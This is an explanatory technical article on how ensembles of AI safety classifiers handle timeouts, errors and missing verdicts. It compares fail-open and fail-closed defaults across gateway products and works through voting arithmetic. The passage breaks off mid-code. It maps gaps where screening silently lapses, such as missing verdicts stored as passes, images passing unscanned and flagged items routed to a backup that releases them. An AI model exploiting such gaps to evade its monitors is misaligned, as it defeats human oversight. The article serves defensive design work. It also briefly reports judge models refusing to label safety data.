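# How ensembles of AI safety classifiers should handle timeouts, errors and missing verdicts

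## What is an ensemble of safety classifiers, and what counts as a missing verdict?

A safety classifier is a program that decides whether a piece of content is harmful. Companies that offer chatbots or AI agents use these classifiers to screen what users send to the main model and what it sends back. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency*, a comparison by a firm that tests AI models, describes their task as deciding whether content is safe and, if not, which policy it breaks. In Microsoft's Foundry platform, a classifier can check content at four points: the user's prompt, a tool call that an agent proposes (such as sending an email or deleting a file), the tool's response, and the final output. Checking the prompt can stop an attack before the main model runs, but checking the output is still useful because a request that looks innocent can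 produce a harmful answer.

Operators often run several classifiers on the same item and combine the answers, mainly because classifiers are good at different things. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared several classifiers by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards catching harmful items without flagging harmless ones. On test items based on the EU's AI Act, the first version of Llama Guard scored 0.691 in one of 27 risk categories and zero in another, while a competing product, LLM Guard, scored 0.670 and 0.654 in the same two. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) describes a broader shift from general to specialised classifiers, and proposes sending each item to the specialist that suits it best. An ensemble instead runs all its classifiers on each item.

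Each classifier in an ensemble is called a detector, and detectors vary widely. *Guardrails*, the catalogue of a Mozilla.ai software library that gives many detectors a common interface, includes small models that only answer yes or no, hosted services that return a severity from 0 to 7, and general language models, called judges, that grade a text against written criteria. The ensemble needs a verdict from each detector, meaning a usable answer on one item. A verdict is either flag (harmful) or pass (harmless), and may include a score. A verdict is missing if the detector has given no usable answer by the time the ensemble decides.

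### From request to decision

The gateway is the program that calls the detectors, collects their verdicts and enforces the result. Traefik's *Parallel LLM Guard*, the documentation for one such product, describes a gateway that sends each user message to every detector at once, so the user waits only as long as the slowest detector takes. The gateway checks the text of each reply against a condition the operator has written. In the documented example, the condition is that the reply contains the word "unsafe". If any reply meets its condition, the gateway cancels the calls still in progress and refuses the request. Otherwise it sends the message to the main model. If the operator has also set up checks on the response, the gateway repeats the procedure on the whole answer before showing the user any of it.

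The any-of rule blocks an item when at least one detector flags it. LiteLLM's *Policy Flow Builder* describes this rule as the simple policy of another gateway, and Future AGI's *Guardrails* offers a choice of any-of, all-of, majority and weighted rules. The first three are k-of-n rules, which block an item when at least k of the n detectors flag it. With three detectors, k = 1 is any-of, k = 2 is majority and k = 3 is all-of. A weighted rule gives some detectors more weight than others. Any such procedure is called an aggregation rule.

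None of these definitions covers a detector that returns no verdict. When a check does not run, a gateway that fails open lets the item through, and one that fails closed blocks it. The gateway can instead hold the item, which means delaying it, retrying the check or sending the item to a person. The operator can also set a quorum, the minimum number of verdicts the gateway must have before it may decide.

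### Three detectors, with invented numbers

Two rates describe a detector when it answers. The catch rate, also called recall, is the share of harmful items that it flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of harmless items that it flags. Suppose an operator runs these three:

| Detector | Catch rate | False-alarm rate | Silent on |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 2% | 0.5% of requests |
| B | 80% | 1% | 1% of requests |
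| C, a language-model judge | 95% | 5% | 3% of requests |

We assume that one request in 100 is harmful and that an error or missing verdict from one detector doesn't make the same failure more likely in another. The second assumption favors the ensemble, since detectors trained on similar examples tend to miss similar items, but it simplifies the arithmetic.

When all three detectors answer, a harmful item gets past the any-of rule only if every detector misses it. The probability of that is 0.10 × 0.20 × 0.05 = 0.001, so the rule catches 99.9% of harmful items. A harmless item gets through only if every detector passes it, which happens with probability 0.98 × 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9217, so the rule wrongly blocks 7.8% of harmless items.

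The 2-of-3 rule blocks in four separate cases, and their probabilities add up:

| Detectors that flag | Harmful item | Harmless item |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.684 | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00001 |
| A and B only | 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.036 | 0.02 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.00019 |
| A and C only | 0.90 × 0.20 × 0.95 = 0.171 | 0.02 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.00099 |
| B and C only | 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.076 | 0.98 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.00049 |
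| Total | 0.967 | 0.00168 |

The 2-of-3 rule catches 96.7% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 0.17% of harmless ones. The rate of wrongful blocks matters a great deal because harmless requests are much more common than harmful ones. Among 100,000 fully checked requests, 1,000 of them harmful, the any-of rule misses one harmful request and blocks about 7,750 harmless ones, while the 2-of-3 rule misses 33 and blocks about 166.

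All three detectors return a verdict on 0.995 × 0.99 × 0.97 = 95.55% of requests. At least one verdict is missing on the other 4.45%, or about one request in 22.

### How a verdict goes missing

How a gateway should handle a missing verdict depends on whether a retry could produce one and whether the service or the item caused the failure. An overloaded server would have failed on any request that arrived at that moment. An item that causes a failure will cause it again each time it is submitted, so the missing verdict may be evidence about the item's content.

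| Cause | Could a retry help? | Where the cause lies |
|---|---|---|
| Timeout | Sometimes, if there is time left | Usually the service; a very long item can also cause it |
| Network or server error | Often, if the fault is brief | The service, unless the item itself crashes the detector |
| Rate limit | After a wait; hardly at all once a quota has run out | The service and the volume of traffic |
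| Input too long or of an unsupported type | No, unless the gateway splits or converts it | The item |
| Judge refuses to read the item | Seldom with the same judge; another judge may answer | The item, in combination with that judge |
| Unreadable output | Sometimes, if the detector's wording varies; never if the parser is wrong | Either |
| Unrecognised result code | No; someone has to change the software | The service, or the gateway's outdated list of codes |
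| Verdict arrives too late | No; the verdict already exists | Usually the service or the gateway's timing |

Standard status codes distinguish common network failures. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, Nottingham and Reschke, 2022), the specification of the web's basic protocol, defines code 503 as a temporary overload or scheduled maintenance, and 504 as a gateway not receiving a reply in time from a server behind it. Code 429 means too many requests, and *Additional HTTP Status Codes* (Nottingham and Fielding, 2012) allows the service to attach a Retry-After header stating how long to wait. Google's design guidance for programmers, *Automatic retry configuration*, recommends automatic retries for only one of Google's error codes, UNAVAILABLE. Among other errors, a request with an invalid argument will never succeed, and an exhausted quota may take hours to recover. The guidance also rules out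 automatic retries after a missed deadline, because software must honour the limit set by the application.

A classifier can time out even when nothing is broken. Future AGI's default limit is 1,000 milliseconds per call, and its table lists four of the available models at about one second each. An operator who uses one of those models with the default limit will probably lose verdicts during normal operation.

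Limits on input are easy to overlook because they may produce no error message. In *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, Na (2026) trained LeanGuard, a small classifier that takes at most 512 tokens, or a few hundred words. If a classifier cuts a longer text to fit its limit, it will still return a readable verdict, but only on the part it kept. Missing support also leaves gaps. Microsoft's guardrails do not cover prompts processed by audio models such as Whisper, and some controls still in preview have no effect when an operator assigns them to an agent.

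Only detectors built on language models refuse, because their own safety training can stop them from processing the material they are supposed to judge. Dahir (2026), in *SomaliBench Eval*, had a Claude model label 800 responses to harmful prompts in English and Somali. The model declined to label 34 of them (4.25%), which Dahir then labelled by hand. Another four calls failed because of temporary technical faults, and all four succeeded when retried. In *JudgeSense* (2026), one judge declined a quarter of the items in a relevance test, while another declined none when given identical prompts. Rewording a prompt could also change whether a judge answered. The refusal rate on everyday traffic is presumably lower than in Dahir's study, which used deliberately harmful material. But both studies were offline evaluations, in which a person has time to fill the gaps, whereas a live gateway has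 perhaps a second to deal with each case.

When a detector's output seems unreadable, the error is often in the program that reads it. Some detectors give their verdict as a single token (a word or fragment of a word), and the calling program compares the probabilities of the "safe" and "unsafe" tokens at that position. *Unread or Unenforced?* (2026) describes a detector that emitted two line breaks before its verdict. A program that read the first position reported a block rate of zero, although the detector blocks almost everything. The fix was to add the probabilities of the two labels and treat a low total as a format failure.

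When a classifier gives its verdict as free text, a parser has to extract the label. The parser in *Context Over Content* (2026) searches for "UNSAFE" before "SAFE", because "UNSAFE" contains "SAFE". If keywords, patterns and scores all fail, it passes the text to another language model. It extracted a label from all 18,240 judgments, but that figure doesn't show how many labels were right. *BioFirewall* (2026), a system that screens AI-assisted genome design, records a refusal to engage separately from a reply it cannot parse. When a reply contains no structured verdict, its parser looks for the words "refuse", "flag" and "allow" in that order and takes the first it finds, so it would record "I see no reason to refuse" as a refusal.

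An unrecognised code causes the same problem: the reply is well formed, but the gateway has no rule for it. For example, one detector in Mozilla.ai's catalogue grades severity in three levels, and a gateway written for "safe" and "unsafe" has no category for the middle one.

Whether a verdict is too late depends on what the gateway allows before it arrives. Arcjet, a security company, points out that input checks in OpenAI's Agents SDK run alongside the agent by default, and OpenAI's guide warns that "the model may already have consumed tokens or run tools" when a check triggers. The agent may have sent an email by then. Pydantic's *Input, Output & Tool Guardrails* describes a parallel mode in which the model may start work but its tools wait for the verdict. A slow detector then makes the user wait, but a flag still prevents the action.

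### How "no answer" turns into a verdict

Whatever the cause, the gateway has to write something into its record, and a record with room only for true and false has no place for silence. Three lines of Python are enough to lose it:

```python
flagged = reply.get("flagged", False)
score = reply.get("score", 0)
block = flagged or score >= 0.5
```

If the reply contains neither field, the first line fills in `False`, the second fills in 0, and the third lets the item through. The record then looks exactly like that of an item the detector examined and found harmless.

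Published software contains the same pattern. According to OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library, a check that fails to run returns `tripwire_triggered=False` by default, the same value as a clean pass. OpenAI's *Types* shows a separate field, `execution_failed`, that lets a program tell the two apart. The result described in *Types* for Mozilla.ai's library has a `valid` field that must be true or false. The score may be empty, but no named field records that the detector returned no verdict.

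A value of 0 can be just as misleading. Protocol Buffers is a common format for messages between programs. Its *Application Note* explains that, under one of the format's two conventions, a field holding 0 may have been set to 0, cleared or never set. In lists of codes, programmers usually reserve 0 for "unknown", but they can't do that with a risk score, because 0 already means the lowest risk.

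Software that reads a classifier's verdict from text can mistake both an "unsafe" label and a missing verdict for a pass. In Pydantic's library, a check should return true to allow an item, but the current version still accepts other values and treats non-empty text as true. A check that returns the label "unsafe" therefore lets the item through, with a warning to the programmer. Under the condition in Traefik's example, a judge's refusal, such as "I can't help with that", would also count as a pass because it doesn't contain the word "unsafe".

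In the three-detector example, suppose the gateway stores a pass whenever C returns no verdict, which happens 3,000 times in 100,000. C then flags 0.97 × 0.95 = 92.2% of harmful items instead of 95%, and 4.85% of harmless ones instead of 5%. The operator sees a slightly less sensitive detector with a slightly lower false-alarm rate, and can't tell from those figures that verdicts are missing.

Missing verdicts can also go unnoticed in evaluation averages. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (2026), a study of a Brazilian-Portuguese language model, used a judge that refused to score two of six safety questions, regardless of the model's answers. The average therefore covered only four questions, and the original report did not disclose this. The corrected version prints the number of scored items beside each result and counts the judge's refusals. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026),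 a multilingual safety evaluation, starts from the stricter rule that missing or unparseable verdicts stay missing. A gateway can follow this rule by storing each verdict as flag, pass or missing, and recording the cause of any missing verdict. Its aggregation rule then needs to specify how to handle missing verdicts, which a default value in the parser previously decided.

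## What do current products do when a safety check does not run?

As of early December 2026, some products release an item when a safety check does not run, others block it, and a few stop and ask a person. The program that calls the detector usually determines what happens, so the same detector can fail open in one product and fail closed in another.

### Azure OpenAI reports the failure inside a successful response

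Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's hosted service for OpenAI's models, filters both prompts and answers. If the filter is down or too slow, the service still completes the request without filtering, according to Microsoft's *Content filtering overview*. The reply has HTTP status 200, the code for success, and contains the generated text. Its `content_filter_results` field contains an error object with the code `content_filter_error` and the message "The contents are not filtered".

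A program can easily overlook this error object. When the filter blocks a prompt, Azure returns status 400. When it blocks an answer, Azure returns status 200 with `finish_reason` set to `content_filter`. In Microsoft's example of a filter that did not run, `finish_reason` is `length`, the same value as for an ordinary answer that reached its length limit. A program that handles both kinds of block will therefore treat the unfiltered answer as if it had passed the filter, unless it also checks for the error object, as Microsoft advises. An application that finds the error can withhold the answer, but the overview lists no setting that makes Azure withhold it.

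MuleSoft sells a gateway that calls Azure AI Content Safety, Microsoft's standalone screening service. MuleSoft's *Azure Content Safety Policy* assigns status 403 to content that breaks the policy and 503 to a failed call to Azure. The gateway returns 503 only if the operator has disabled fail-open. With fail-open disabled, the caller can tell from the status code alone whether a detector flagged the item or gave no verdict.

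### Google's Model Armor fails open in one product and closed in another

Model Armor, Google Cloud's screening service, is a small ensemble of filters for child sexual abuse material, malicious links, topics such as hate speech, attempts to manipulate the model, and sensitive data. Google Cloud's *Class SanitizationResult (0.4.0)* defines separate fields for the match state and the invocation result. The match state is `MATCH_FOUND` if at least one filter matched, which is the any-of rule, and `NO_MATCH_FOUND` otherwise. The invocation result is `SUCCESS` if every filter ran, `PARTIAL` if some filters failed or Model Armor skipped them, and `FAILURE` if none ran.

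A caller needs both fields to know what it has received:

| Match state | Invocation result | What the caller has |
|---|---|---|
| `MATCH_FOUND` | `SUCCESS` or `PARTIAL` | A flag; under any-of, the filters that did not run could not reverse it |
| `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `SUCCESS` | A pass from every filter |
| `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `PARTIAL` | A pass from some filters and silence from the rest |
| `NO_MATCH_FOUND` | `FAILURE` | No verdict |

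A gateway that reads only the match state would record all of the last three rows as passes. Google Cloud reserves the value 0 for "unspecified" in its reference for the invocation result, last updated on October 29, 2026, so an empty field can't be mistaken for a success. Each filter also has its own execution state. Google's reference for that field, dated April 28, 2026, lists server errors and permission problems as reasons Google Cloud skips a filter.

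These fields describe a failure but don't specify what the calling product should do next. The product needs its own rule for that, if only because it gets no reply when Model Armor is unreachable.

Google's Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, which runs Gemini models for companies, can call Model Armor to screen prompts and responses. If Model Armor is unreachable, has an internal error or isn't available in the region, the platform skips the check and continues. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* warns that this can expose unscreened prompts or responses. The platform still reports permission and quota problems if the operator has chosen to block violations. If Model Armor is available in the region but the template containing the operator's filter settings is missing, the request fails.

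Google's Discovery Engine, an interface for building search and assistant applications, lets the operator choose what happens when Model Armor fails. Google Cloud's *Discovery Engine V1BETA API*, last updated on June 18, 2026, lists two options, `FAIL_OPEN` and `FAIL_CLOSED`, and treats an unspecified value as `FAIL_CLOSED`. By default, Discovery Engine therefore does the opposite of the Gemini platform during a Model Armor outage.

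### Claude Code denies an action without a verdict

Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, which can edit files and run commands on a user's computer. In auto mode, a second model, the classifier, reviews actions in place of the user. Claude Code skips this review for actions that the user's rules already decide, and it automatically approves most file reads and most edits in the working directory. The other actions, mainly shell commands and network operations, need a verdict from the classifier before they run.

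In many Claude Code sessions, Anthropic's server reviews actions as part of the request that produces the agent's response. In others, Claude Code sends separate requests to a classifier. This difference matters when a review is missing.

If the server does not review the session, Claude Code sends its own classifier requests instead. Anthropic gives two common causes: a proxy that drops the review data, and a platform, region or credential that doesn't yet have server-side checks. If the server does review the session but gives no verdict on an action, Claude Code denies it. This happens when the response ends before the review results arrive or when Claude Code can't read them. On a direct connection to Anthropic, it also happens when the server's check fails, for example by timing out. A proxy can therefore cause the fallback by removing the results from a complete response, or a denial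 by cutting the response short.

When Claude Code denies an action, it tells the agent whether one retry can help, and it sometimes enforces a wait first. After ten responses in a row without a verdict, it stops the turn. In an interactive session, the user sees a warning and can restart the count by sending another message. A run started by a script ends with an execution error. If a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) reaches the limit, it stops early and the main agent receives its unfinished work with a note. Before version 2.1.280, Claude Code had no such limit and denied each action without ever ending the turn.

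Claude Code's own classifier requests can fail in four documented ways:

| Reason for the missing verdict | What Claude Code does | Can a retry help? |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier model is unavailable, for example because of a rate limit, overload or timeout | Does not run the action, and names the cause if it can | Usually, after a few seconds |
| The reply is unreadable | Blocks the action | Usually |
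| A separate safety check refuses the classifier's request | Denies the action and tells the agent to continue with other tasks | No; the same conversation will trigger the check again |
| The conversation is too long and Claude Code can't shorten it | Asks the user to decide; without a user to ask, does not run the action | Only after someone shortens the conversation |

In the third case, a safety filter stops the classifier from giving a verdict. Claude Code sends the classifier part of the conversation, and material from an earlier message can trigger the filter even if the proposed action is harmless. Claude Code denies the action but now tells the agent that the denial is not a judgment on it. Auto mode pauses after three real blocks in a row or 20 in total, and these denials don't count toward either limit. Before version 2.1.225, Claude Code counted them and gave the agent the same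 rejection message as for a dangerous action.

Before Claude Code version 2.1.216, an expired login token made every classifier request fail, so auto mode denied every action it needed to check until someone refreshed the token. Claude Code now refreshes the token automatically and retries once.

A check can also return a verdict that doesn't apply. If a hook (a script that the user has attached to Claude Code) changes a command after the server has reviewed it, the review covers only the old command. Claude Code can deny the changed command, and doesn't count that denial towards the ten. If the user switches permission modes during a check, Claude Code discards a verdict that the new mode would not have requested.

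Subagents' final reports are exempt from denial. The classifier reviews each action while the subagent works, then reviews the finished work and the report. If the classifier is unavailable for that last review, the main agent still receives the report, with a note to verify the work before acting on it. If the classifier does run and flags a problem, the main agent still receives the report, with only a security warning added.

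A denial is less disruptive here than in a chatbot, because the agent can often continue by another route. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how denials are returned to the agent as results, and the agent then looks for a safer way to do the task. The article also describes scripted runs ending after too many real blocks, but under the current documentation those runs continue without the blocked action and end with an error only after the ten responses without a server verdict.

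### Gateways set the default separately for each detector

LiteLLM's gateway can call detectors from dozens of vendors, and their defaults differ. For vendors that use its common interface, LiteLLM's *Generic Guardrail API* has two settings, both of which block requests by default when a detector fails. `unreachable_fallback` covers network errors, timeouts and the status codes 502, 503 and 504. `fail_on_error` covers any error, including a malformed reply. If an operator changes only the first setting, requests pass during an outage, but an unreadable reply still blocks them. Changing the second lets requests through on every failure, though a valid "blocked" verdict still blocks them. LiteLLM logs each bypass at the critical level. It sends each check only once unless the operator sets `num_retries`, which allows up to five further attempts after a timeout or lost connection.

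By contrast, LiteLLM's default for Cygnal, a detector from the security company Gray Swan, is to let a request through when the check fails to return a valid score. LiteLLM's *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail* gives a 30-second timeout and a `fail_open` setting that is true unless the operator changes it. The gateway counts a missing score, a number outside 0 to 1 or a score written as text as a failed check, which avoids recording a missing score as 0. With the default setting, the request still goes through, and the log records `guardrail_failed_to_respond`.

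Other detectors on the same gateway fail closed, but the name of the setting that controls this varies. It is `block_on_error` in LiteLLM's PromptGuard and XecGuard integrations and `unreachable_fallback` in its Vigil Guard integration. Operators have to read each name carefully, since `fail_open: true` and `block_on_error: false` mean the same thing. Fiddler, another detector vendor, warns that LiteLLM versions before 1.91.0 accept `fail_on_error` but silently ignore it.

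An ensemble behaves differently when its detectors have different defaults. In the earlier three-detector example, if all three fail closed under the any-of rule, missing verdicts alone block 4.45% of requests, regardless of content. If C, the language-model judge, fails open instead, missing verdicts block a request only when they come from A or B, and the figure falls to 1 − 0.995 × 0.99 = 1.5%. Only A and B then check the 3% of requests for which C returns no verdict.

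Attachments need their own rule. According to LiteLLM's *Google Cloud Model Armor*, the gateway by default blocks a document if it has only a link or file number for it, if the document exceeds 4 MB, or if the gateway can't decode it. With `fail_on_error: false`, it lets all three kinds through unscanned. With `skip_unscannable_attachments`, it lets through only documents for which it has just a link or file number, and still blocks when Model Armor itself fails. Images pass unscanned even under the strict default because Model Armor's file interface doesn't support them, so a harmful instruction in a picture would get through.

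#### When an error and a flag follow the same path

LiteLLM's Flow Builder lets an operator run detectors in sequence instead of all at once. Each step has one action for a pass and one for a fail, and an error counts as a fail. To handle outages, LiteLLM suggests sending a failed request to a second detector or back to the same one. But a request that the first detector flags takes the same route, and goes through if the second detector passes it.

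That turns a backup into an all-of rule. If A comes first and B second, the sequence blocks a harmful item only when both flag it, which happens with probability 0.90 × 0.80 = 72%, less than either detector would catch alone. A preview build of LiteLLM's documentation describes an optional `on_error` action that lets an operator block on a flag and try the backup only after a technical failure. If the operator leaves `on_error` out, errors still follow the same path as flags.

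#### Unrecognised results and unread text

Kong, another gateway, has a Model Armor plugin. Until version 3.14, the plugin silently ignored any filter result whose type it did not recognise, so it would have discarded a flag from a new filter. It now blocks the request, which can stop harmless requests after Google adds a filter. Kong's *AI GCP Model Armor* advises operators to include only supported filters in their templates.

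For other errors, the plugin has a `stop_on_error` setting. An example from Pulumi, whose software lets operators configure services through code, sets it to true and the timeout to 10,000. Pulumi's example for its version of Kong's custom-detector plugin uses the same values.

Neither setting helps if the gateway gives the detector the wrong text, because the detector can then work correctly and still find nothing to flag. In version 3.16, released on September 15, 2026, Kong fixed a fault that had kept its plugins from extracting the prompt from some requests in OpenAI's format.

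#### A default that changed

API7's gateway, AISIX, runs detectors in a chain and blocks an item if any of them flags it. In version 0.11.0, API7 changed the default for `fail_open` from true to false. If a configuration file omits the setting, the gateway now blocks requests during an outage, whereas earlier versions let them through. For detectors that call an outside service, operators can set this behavior separately for prompts and responses.

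An upgrade can also loosen protection. The AISIX gateway's built-in keyword and personal-data detectors used to ignore the `fail_open` setting. According to *Guardrail Behavior*, the gateway's documentation, the setting now applies to them, so an existing `fail_open: true` lets through content they can't read, even if the operator changes nothing. The only exception is that the gateway always refuses a streamed response it is already holding back if it finds nothing in the response that it can scan.

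AISIX gives unusually detailed reasons when a check does not run. If it refuses content it could not scan, the error can carry the code `guardrail_unavailable`. If it lets the content through, it records a cause in a bypass field, such as `lakera_timeout`, which means that the detector from the vendor Lakera timed out. A request can have both a bypass and a block if one detector fails open and another flags the request. An empty bypass field doesn't prove that screening took place, because AISIX never screens files that users upload through its Files routes and doesn't record that they went unscreened.

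By default, OpenAI's Guardrails library treats a check that hits an error as a clean pass. Setting `raise_guardrail_errors=True` makes it raise an exception instead, but this setting applies to the whole client and not to individual detectors. OpenAI calls the default "fail-safe" and the strict mode "fail-secure", so a reader who takes "fail-safe" to mean "blocks on failure" will choose the wrong mode.

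### Does any product offer a quorum?

None of these products documents a true quorum, such as "decide only if at least two of three detectors have answered", but their settings can produce the two extremes. If all n detectors fail closed under the any-of rule, the gateway releases an item only after every detector has passed it. If they all fail open, it can release an item without any verdicts.

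Future AGI offers majority voting, but this doesn't by itself ensure a quorum (a minimum number of verdicts), because it counts flags and not verdicts. An operator could build a quorum on Model Armor by writing a rule that counts the filters whose execution state is a success. The closest built-in arrangement is Claude Code's fallback, which replaces the first classifier with a second instead of combining their verdicts.

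The table below gives each product's documented behaviour. If a source has no date or version, the entry reflects the documentation as of early December 2026.

| Product and date or version | When the check does not run | What the caller or operator can see | What the operator can configure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Azure OpenAI, December 2026 | Completes the request unfiltered | Status 200 with `content_filter_error` inside | No setting listed; the application can withhold the answer |
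| MuleSoft: Azure policy, December 2026 | Depends on the fail-open setting | Status 503 if fail-open is off | Fail-open on or off |
| Google Cloud: Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, December 2026 | Skips Model Armor and continues | Screening results in Cloud Logging, if enabled | Inspect only, or inspect and block; neither stops requests during an outage |
| Google Cloud: Discovery Engine, June 18, 2026 | Rejects the request by default | A rejected request | `FAIL_OPEN` or `FAIL_CLOSED` |
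| Anthropic: Claude Code auto mode, version 2.1.280 or later | Denies the action; may ask the user if the conversation is too long | A denial, often with its cause; a stop after ten responses without a server verdict | Server review on or off; another permission mode |
| LiteLLM: common interface, December 2026 | Blocks the request | An error, or a critical log entry after a bypass | Unreachable services and all errors separately; retries |
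| LiteLLM: Cygnal, December 2026 | Lets the request through | `guardrail_failed_to_respond` in the log | `fail_open`; timeout |
| LiteLLM: Model Armor, version 1.92.0 or later | Blocks the request; images pass unscanned | An error, with the reason for a blocked attachment | All errors, or only attachments without inline content |
| Kong: Model Armor, version 3.14 or later | Blocks unrecognised filter results; `stop_on_error` governs other errors | A blocked request | `stop_on_error`; timeout |
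| *Guardrail Behavior*: AISIX, version 0.11.0 or later | Blocks the item | A failure code, or a recorded reason for a bypass | Each detector, with separate input and output settings for outside services |
| OpenAI: Guardrails library, December 2026 | Continues as after a clean pass | A separate `execution_failed` field | Exceptions on or off for the whole client |

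## What should a missing vote count as, and how many verdicts are enough?

A 2-of-3 rule needs three votes. When one detector doesn't return a verdict, the gateway can count the missing vote as a pass, count it as a flag, or leave it out and apply a new threshold to the votes that arrived.

In the earlier three-detector example, the two-vote rule caught 96.7% of harmful items and wrongly blocked 0.17% of harmless ones when all three detectors voted. Suppose that C, the language-model judge, times out. If the gateway counts the missing vote as a pass, it blocks an item only when A and B both flag it, which happens for 0.90 × 0.80 = 72% of harmful items and 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.02% of harmless ones. If the gateway counts the missing vote as a flag, a flag from either A or B is enough to block the item, which happens for 1 − 0.10 × 0.20 = 98% of harmful items and 1 − 0.98 × 0.99 = 3.0% of harmless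 ones.

Leaving C out doesn't avoid the choice. Two votes remain, and the new threshold must be either one flag, which is "A or B", or two, which is "A and B". The same thing happens whichever detector is silent:

| Silent detector | Counted as a pass: both others must flag | Counted as a flag: either other can block |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catches 76%, wrongly blocks 0.05% | Catches 99%, wrongly blocks 6.0% |
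| B | Catches 85.5%, wrongly blocks 0.10% | Catches 99.5%, wrongly blocks 6.9% |
| C | Catches 72%, wrongly blocks 0.02% | Catches 98%, wrongly blocks 3.0% |

A programmer can make this choice without noticing. Suppose the code blocks an item when `flags > votes / 2`. It then needs two flags whether two or three detectors vote. If the programmer writes `>=` instead, the code still needs two flags out of three, but only one out of two. Both versions give the same result whenever all three detectors answer, so tests of that case won't reveal the difference, which appears when a detector fails in live use.

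C returns no verdict on about 3,000 of every 100,000 requests. If the missing verdicts are unrelated to content, about 30 of those requests are harmful. Counting a missing verdict as a pass lets through about 8 harmful requests and wrongly blocks at most one harmless request. Counting it as a flag lets through at most one harmful request and wrongly blocks about 89 harmless ones. Flagging therefore adds about 11 wrongful blocks for each extra harmful request it stops. That many wrongful blocks may be acceptable for an agent that can delete files but too many for a homework helper.

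With more detectors, leaving the missing votes out becomes a real third option. Let n be the number of detectors, k the number of flags the rule requires and m the number of missing votes. Counting the missing votes as passes requires k flags from the n − m detectors that answered. Counting them as flags requires only k − m. Leaving them out allows any threshold from 1 to n − m. The next table applies this to a 3-of-5 rule with two silent detectors, assuming that each detector independently catches 90% of harmful items and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones:

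| Treatment of the two missing votes | Resulting rule | Catch rate | Wrongly blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None missing | 3-of-5 | 99.1% | 0.008% |
| Count as passes | 3-of-3 | 72.9% | 0.0008% |
| Leave out, keep a majority | 2-of-3 | 97.2% | 0.12% |
| Count as flags | 1-of-3 | 99.9% | 5.9% |

The majority of the remaining votes comes closest to the full rule here, though it still misses about three times as many harmful items.

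If enough votes are missing, the remaining votes can't change the outcome. When missing votes count as flags, every item is blocked if the number missing, m, is at least k, the number of flags needed to block. Under an any-of rule, one fail-closed detector therefore blocks everything whenever it is down, whereas under 2-of-3, an item is still blocked only if at least one of the other two detectors flags it. When missing votes count as passes, every item affected is released if k is greater than n − m, the number of votes that remain. Under an all-of rule, a single outage is enough to release everything.

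### How industrial safety systems write the choice down

Refineries and chemical plants use the same kind of voting. Several sensors measure something such as the pressure in a vessel, and the safety system shuts the process down ("trips" it) when enough of them report danger. Engineers write 2oo3 for "two out of three". In an example from Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018), adding a second device under 1oo2 voting, the engineers' term for any-of, cuts the probability of failing to trip when needed from 3.3% to 0.14% but doubles the rate of false trips. Under 2oo2 voting, both devices must vote to trip, so one device stuck in the "normal" position prevents a shutdown.

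A 2oo3 system with one broken unit turns into one of these two arrangements. *Safety Instrumented Systems Verification*, an engineering textbook, explains that the outcome depends on how the unit broke. If its circuit fails open, it votes permanently for a shutdown, and the other two units effectively run as 1oo2. If its circuit fails closed, it can never vote for a shutdown, and they run as 2oo2. These are the rules "A or B" and "A and B". (Electrical engineers use "open" and "closed" for the circuit, so here the open circuit is the one that stops the process.)

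Modern plant controllers receive an explicit "bad" status from a broken sensor, and engineers must decide how to count it. *Technologies for Configuring Voting Blocks Associated with a Process Control System* (2021), a US patent application, gives the example of a two-out-of-three (2oo3) block whose inputs are "bad", "normal" and "trip". One implementation shuts the plant down and another keeps it running. Engineers have usually programmed this behavior by hand, and the application warns that their mistakes could be life-threatening. It proposes a menu of settings instead. An engineer could treat the first bad input as normal and a second one as a vote to trip, or treat both as votes to trip once two have failed. Another setting trips the block automatically when too few good inputs remain to reach the required number of votes, as when a 2oo3 block has two bad inputs and only one good one.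 A related filing, *Technologies for configuring voting blocks associated with a process control system*, describes a setting that prevents this automatic trip.

The standards require engineers to record such decisions before they build the system. IEC 61508 is the general international standard for electronic safety systems, and IEC 61511 is the version for the process industries. According to *Automatic Configuration of a Safety Instrumented System* (Diaz, 2021), IEC 61511 requires a written safety requirements specification, which should state each safety function's safe state, voting arrangement, trip delays, and overrides for maintenance and startup. The controller Diaz describes can stop technicians from bypassing several sensors at once, and can cancel a bypass after a set time.

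That time limit matters because a weakened rule can easily become permanent. Risknowlogy's *Graceful Degradation in Functional Safety*, a guide to IEC 61508, recommends degraded operation only where diagnostics reliably detect faults and the organisation monitors the time spent in that mode. It advises against relying on degraded operation where one cause could disable several channels. In a white paper on machinery, ZVEI, the German electrical industry's association, likewise says that degraded operation should be time-limited, documented and possible only under defined faults. ZVEI noted that no standard yet described such operation, but saw no conflict with IEC 61508.

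The comparison with a gateway has limits. A plant usually has a defined safe state, while a gateway that blocks everything fails its harmless users, who are nearly all of them. But an operator can borrow the habit of writing the rule down. For a 2-of-3 rule, four lines are enough:

| Verdicts received | Decision |
|---|---|
| Three | The majority's verdict |
| Two that agree | Their shared verdict |
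| Two that disagree | Block, release or hold, as the operator has chosen in advance |
| One or none | No decision from the vote; a separate fallback applies |

If C has been down all day, the operator is running a two-detector ensemble and should deliberately choose a rule for it.

### When the missing vote can't change the result

Two matching verdicts settle a 2-of-3 vote, so C matters only when A and B disagree. They disagree on 0.90 × 0.20 + 0.10 × 0.80 = 26% of harmful items and 0.02 × 0.99 + 0.98 × 0.01 = 3.0% of harmless ones. These are also the gaps between "A or B" and "A and B" in the first table, because the two rules give different results only when A and B disagree.

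A gateway can therefore decide as soon as no missing vote could change the result. To find out, it works out the decision twice, once with every missing vote as a pass and once with every missing vote as a flag. If the two decisions match, it is finished. For a k-of-n rule, the test is short:

```python
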